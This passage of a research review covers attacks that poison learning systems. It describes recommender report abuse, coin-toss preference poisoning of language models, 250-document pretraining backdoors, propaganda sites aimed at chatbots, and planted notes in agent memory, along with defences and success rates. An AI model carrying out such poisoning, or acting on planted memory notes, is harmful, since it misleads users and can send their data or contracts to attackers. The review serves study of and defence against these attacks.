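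An outsider would find this strategy hard to carry out, because the risk estimates are internal to the platform. Reporting the most popular videos was much less effective. When a group of 0.2 per cent reported a tenth of their videos this way, ranking quality fell by about 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the strongest strategy. The adversaries also couldn't choose which videos lost exposure. When they reported every video with a certain tag, those videos lost no more exposure than when they reported the same number at random, because the threshold depends on the number of reports, not on which videos are reported.

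These attackers don't need to earn trust first, because the system treats every report as honest. Even without malice, a few people who often press the button because they are bored with repeats would tighten the filter for everyone, causing more repeats.

De Toni and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each user, based only on that user's reports. Against the strongest strategy, this improved ranking quality by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed about 99 per cent of the repeats. But the method needs a long history from each user. To guarantee that a user rejects at most one item in a thousand, the threshold formula requires at least 999 past records from that user, even if none of them is a rejection. For new users, the researchers suggest starting with a preset threshold or borrowing one from similar users, though borrowing would again give attackers a reason to make fake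 accounts that imitate real users.

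## Can language models be steered through feedback, web text and stored memory?

Many language models, like recommender systems, learn from their users' ratings, so anyone with an account can supply part of the training data. Outsiders can also publish web pages that a future model will train on, or send an AI assistant a document that leads it to save a false note and act on it weeks later. Most of these attackers use a simpler strategy than an opponent who steers a bandit algorithm or a mean-based learner. They plant something once, or repeat a fixed script, and wait for it to take effect.

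### Rewarding the wrong answer

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that people rated highly and less likely to give those they disliked. A user who wants to spread a false claim this way can only rate the model's replies, not write them, and the model will hardly ever produce a claim that contradicts what it has learned. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way around this, in which the attacker asks the model to toss a coin and give a true reply for heads and a false one for tails, then upvotes the false replies.

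A simplified calculation shows why even odds suit the attacker. Suppose the model has two possible replies and gives the false one with probability $p$. The attacker can then upvote it in a fraction $p$ of attempts. Each upvote strengthens it in proportion to $1-p$, because training has little left to add once the model nearly always gives that reply. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 1/2$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, so the coin toss makes each attempt about 25 times as effective as it would be if the model gave the false reply 1% of the time.

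Hillel and colleagues trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 simulated ratings. An attacker who wanted the model to treat an invented animal as real supplied 200 of them. In multiple-choice tests, the model picked the false description 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 65 per cent afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. Honest ratings diluted the attack very little, since 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones still produced a rate of 73 per cent.

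The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer open questions in its own words. Asked about the animal or the news, it relied on what it had already learned, even when the attacker had supplied 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was the exception, as the model switched off a security check in 60 per cent of its open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to replace something it has learned.

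The training method matters too. The results above are for KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the corresponding figures for the invented animal were only 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found limited effects with DPO, even though its attacker could supply the replies as well as the ratings. When a tenth of the pairs trained models to criticise AI unprompted whenever a certain topic came up, the attack succeeded in 30 per cent of tests on one model and 7 per cent on another. Both models had learned to prefer the poisoned reply in nearly all the training pairs, but their own replies only partly reflected this preference. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that likewise found that an attacker who adds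 preference data may need a lot of it.

Nobody has shown the coin-toss attack on a deployed system. One person could easily submit a few hundred ratings, but a commercial provider may filter them or discount accounts that behave oddly. The attacker in the experiment did not adapt to what the model had learned. Providers retrain periodically, so a more patient attacker could test each new version and concentrate on the claims the model had begun to repeat.

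The available proofs don't cover this attack. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 version of DPO with a guarantee for noisy feedback, but random errors partly cancel, while an attacker's ratings all push in the same direction. Ghitu and Wicker's vote among 20 models covers deliberate poisoning but can't withstand more than ten poisoned examples. The certificate by Bose and colleagues covers an attacker who adapts and never stops, but only for a linear model trained on fixed features.

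### Two hundred and fifty documents

Before preference training, a language model learns from a large collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on later stages of training usually need access that an ordinary web publisher doesn't have. Until recently, researchers measured web poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made it look impractical for large models, because even one document in a thousand means millions of documents when the collection has billions.

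Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters to whether an attack succeeds. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and the others on half or twice that. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever someone used the trigger. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only with the trigger, is called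 a *backdoor*.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion.

This differs from poisoning an average, where each honest example cancels part of the attack. One likely reason is that honest documents never contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

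The result doesn't show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the largest of these models is small by current standards. In a related test, researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines the harder question of whether planted web text can make a finished agent carry out a particular action.

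An attacker who poisons web text plants documents once, without seeing the training run, and has to wait for a crawler to collect them. The defender can inspect the collected data, but filters may miss well-disguised poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison in fine-tuning data can survive defences applied to the dataset. Its tests included a language model that removed suspicious examples and another that paraphrased them.

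Levine and Feizi's voting method can in principle guarantee that planted documents won't change an answer. But to guarantee this against 250 planted documents, a provider would need at least 500 models, each trained on its own share of the web. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a small model, but only for one stage of fine-tuning. If 500 models were each pretrained on a five-hundredth of the data, they would lack most of what makes a large language model useful.

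### Propaganda written for machines

Some publishers already appear to be trying to influence chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in bulk. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to aim at chatbots more than at human readers. An audit in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and signs that language models had absorbed some of it.

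It is harder to establish whether this has changed chatbots' answers. The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55 per cent of answers and gave no real answer in another 18.22 per cent, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. But many chatbots search the web before they answer, so these figures don't show whether a chatbot repeated a story because it had trained on it or because it had just found it online.

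More recent audits suggest that propaganda reaches assistants' answers through search. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The rate didn't rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. These figures count citations, and an answer can cite a propaganda site to rebut it.

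The choice of questions also has a large effect. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately asked about topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. The think tank Demos got a much lower figure when it tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52 per cent rebutted them.

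These audits show a weakness in deployed assistants, but provide little evidence of slow poisoning through training. If an assistant repeats a claim because the only pages on the subject come from a propaganda site, the publisher didn't need a long campaign, and the problem should shrink once reliable pages appear. The audits also don't show whether publishers monitor chatbots' answers and adjust in response. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites for assistants to exclude, but a publisher might get around it by moving its articles to a new address.

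### Notes that outlast the conversation

The third route, stored memory, affects one user at a time but takes much less effort than the other two. Many assistants now save notes about a user's contacts, preferences and usual procedures, and retrieve the relevant ones in later conversations. An attacker might send an email claiming that a colleague has a new address, which the assistant saves. Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send the colleague a contract, and it sends the contract to the attacker.

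A planted note can gain trust just by entering an agent's memory, whereas the two-adviser learner had to see ten correct answers before it trusted the liar. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent rewrites a web page in its own words when it saves a note, so the note later looks like the agent's own knowledge, with no sign that it came from an untrusted source.

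*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage of such an attack on six leading models. It combined ordinary documents with 700 attacks, 500 about the user's preferences or beliefs and 200 about actions the assistant should take. An attacking model wrote the hidden text, and a second model criticised failed attempts until the text worked on many different documents.

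When the assistant decided what to remember, it saved the false preference in 64 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For actions, the range was 6.5 to 97 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant in both tests. If the user later asked about something related, the system retrieved the note at least 90 per cent of the time. Once retrieved, the note influenced 42 to 89 per cent of these conversations and tasks. Across all three stages (saving, retrieval and influence), attacks on preferences succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of cases and attacks on actions in 3 to 66 per cent. On unrelated requests, no model's overall success rate exceeded 5 per cent.

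Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22. Planted notes can therefore enter the memory of deployed products. But the researchers used only attacks that had succeeded in their earlier tests, so these figures don't measure how often a typical attack would work. They also cover only the first stage of the attack, in which the assistant saves the note.

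Attackers outside the laboratory have noticed this route too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team reported on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memory for profit.

### How long a planted note lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in the first of a series of office tasks and tracked its effects on the later ones. They compared five memory systems, all with the same language model. They also had another model repeatedly rewrite the instruction, using feedback from trial runs in a separate test environment. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

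| Memory system | Original instruction | Optimised instruction | Mixed tasks, after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Optimising for later tasks sometimes made the instruction less effective at first. With Mem0, the agent immediately followed the optimised text in 10 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for the original, but it did what the attacker wanted in nearly three times as many later tasks. This is the closest these experiments come to an attacker who gives up an early gain for a larger one later, although the attacker adapted only before planting the text.

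An agent that acts on a planted note may also record what it did, which copies the instruction into a new note. Dash and colleagues describe a worse case, in agents that turn completed tasks into reusable procedures. If a procedure contains a harmful step, each run that finishes without an error counts as evidence that the procedure works, and later improvements build on that step. The recommender in *The Like Trap* had to keep showing the victim new posts, but here the attack can continue through the agent's own records.

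The attack is weaker when the assistant's memory already holds genuine conversations. The last column of the table comes from tests with more varied tasks, which already made the planted note less relevant, but adding the earlier conversations reduced its effect further in all five systems. With Letta, the share of later tasks in which the planted text resurfaced fell from 56 to 8 per cent. An attacker therefore does best against a new assistant with an almost empty memory, just as fake film ratings work best before genuine ones accumulate. Even with a long history, though, the agent using Memora followed the planted instruction at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

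### Defences for memory

The simplest defence is to tell the assistant not to save anything that a document asks it to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a version of this instruction that a program had refined against many attacks. They also tested a plainer instruction combined with markers around all outside text. They then let the attacker adapt to each defence. The table shows how often the assistant saved a false preference.

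| Model | No defence | Refined instruction | Refined instruction, adapted attack | Instruction and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

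Both defences held completely or almost completely for two of the models. For the others, which defence worked better depended on the model, and testing only against the original attack would have made the refined instruction look nearly perfect.

Filters that look for commands can miss a planted note, because the note doesn't need to contain one. In Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attackers sent emails and calendar invitations to five kinds of agent. The agents stored about 98 per cent of the false information and acted on it in about 60 per cent of tests. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for hidden instructions, it caught 85 per cent of the bluntly worded messages but only 6 per cent of those that politely stated a false fact.

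Torres and colleagues' own defence scores each note on its source, sensitivity and potential for harm before saving it, then checks it again when the agent retrieves it. Its strictest form cut the average success rate of attacks to below 12 per cent with three of the four language models and to 20 per cent with the fourth, with little loss of usefulness in the agents. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who know about it.

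*SMSR* (2026) proves that a fixed filter that judges notes at retrieval by their content alone can't guarantee protection against an adaptive attacker with unlimited resources. The proof assumes that for any request, there is some fluent text that the system will score as closely related. The paper's own defence is certified because it picks notes at random, regardless of content, but the certificate holds only if the number of planted notes is limited.

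Other defences track where a note came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a planted note written in a confident tone gets a high trust score if the system looks only at content. The paper therefore caps a note's score at the trustworthiness of its source, and the cap stays in place when the agent rewrites the note.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) proves that a strict three-step labelling policy stops attackers from stealing data through memory.

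1. When an agent reads anything from an untrusted source, the system marks the whole session as tainted.
2. Every note that the agent saves in a tainted session carries the same mark.
3. When the agent later retrieves a marked note, the new session becomes tainted too, and the agent can't use tools that could send data out.

The proof doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker. It also holds if the attacker adapts, as long as the system applies the labels correctly. But a client's genuine change of address would carry the same label as a false one, so the agent couldn't act on either. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises an earlier defence for never letting legitimate outside information lead to action. Its alternative bases a note's authority on where the note came from, and machine-checked proofs show that the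 agent's own summaries can't raise that authority.

These policies restrict what an agent may do, but a planted note can also do harm just by being wrong. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that an agent working from false information still follows its normal procedure, so controls on that procedure have nothing to block. If an attacker plants a false note that the user prefers a certain brand, the assistant can recommend that brand without using a forbidden tool or sending data to the attacker.
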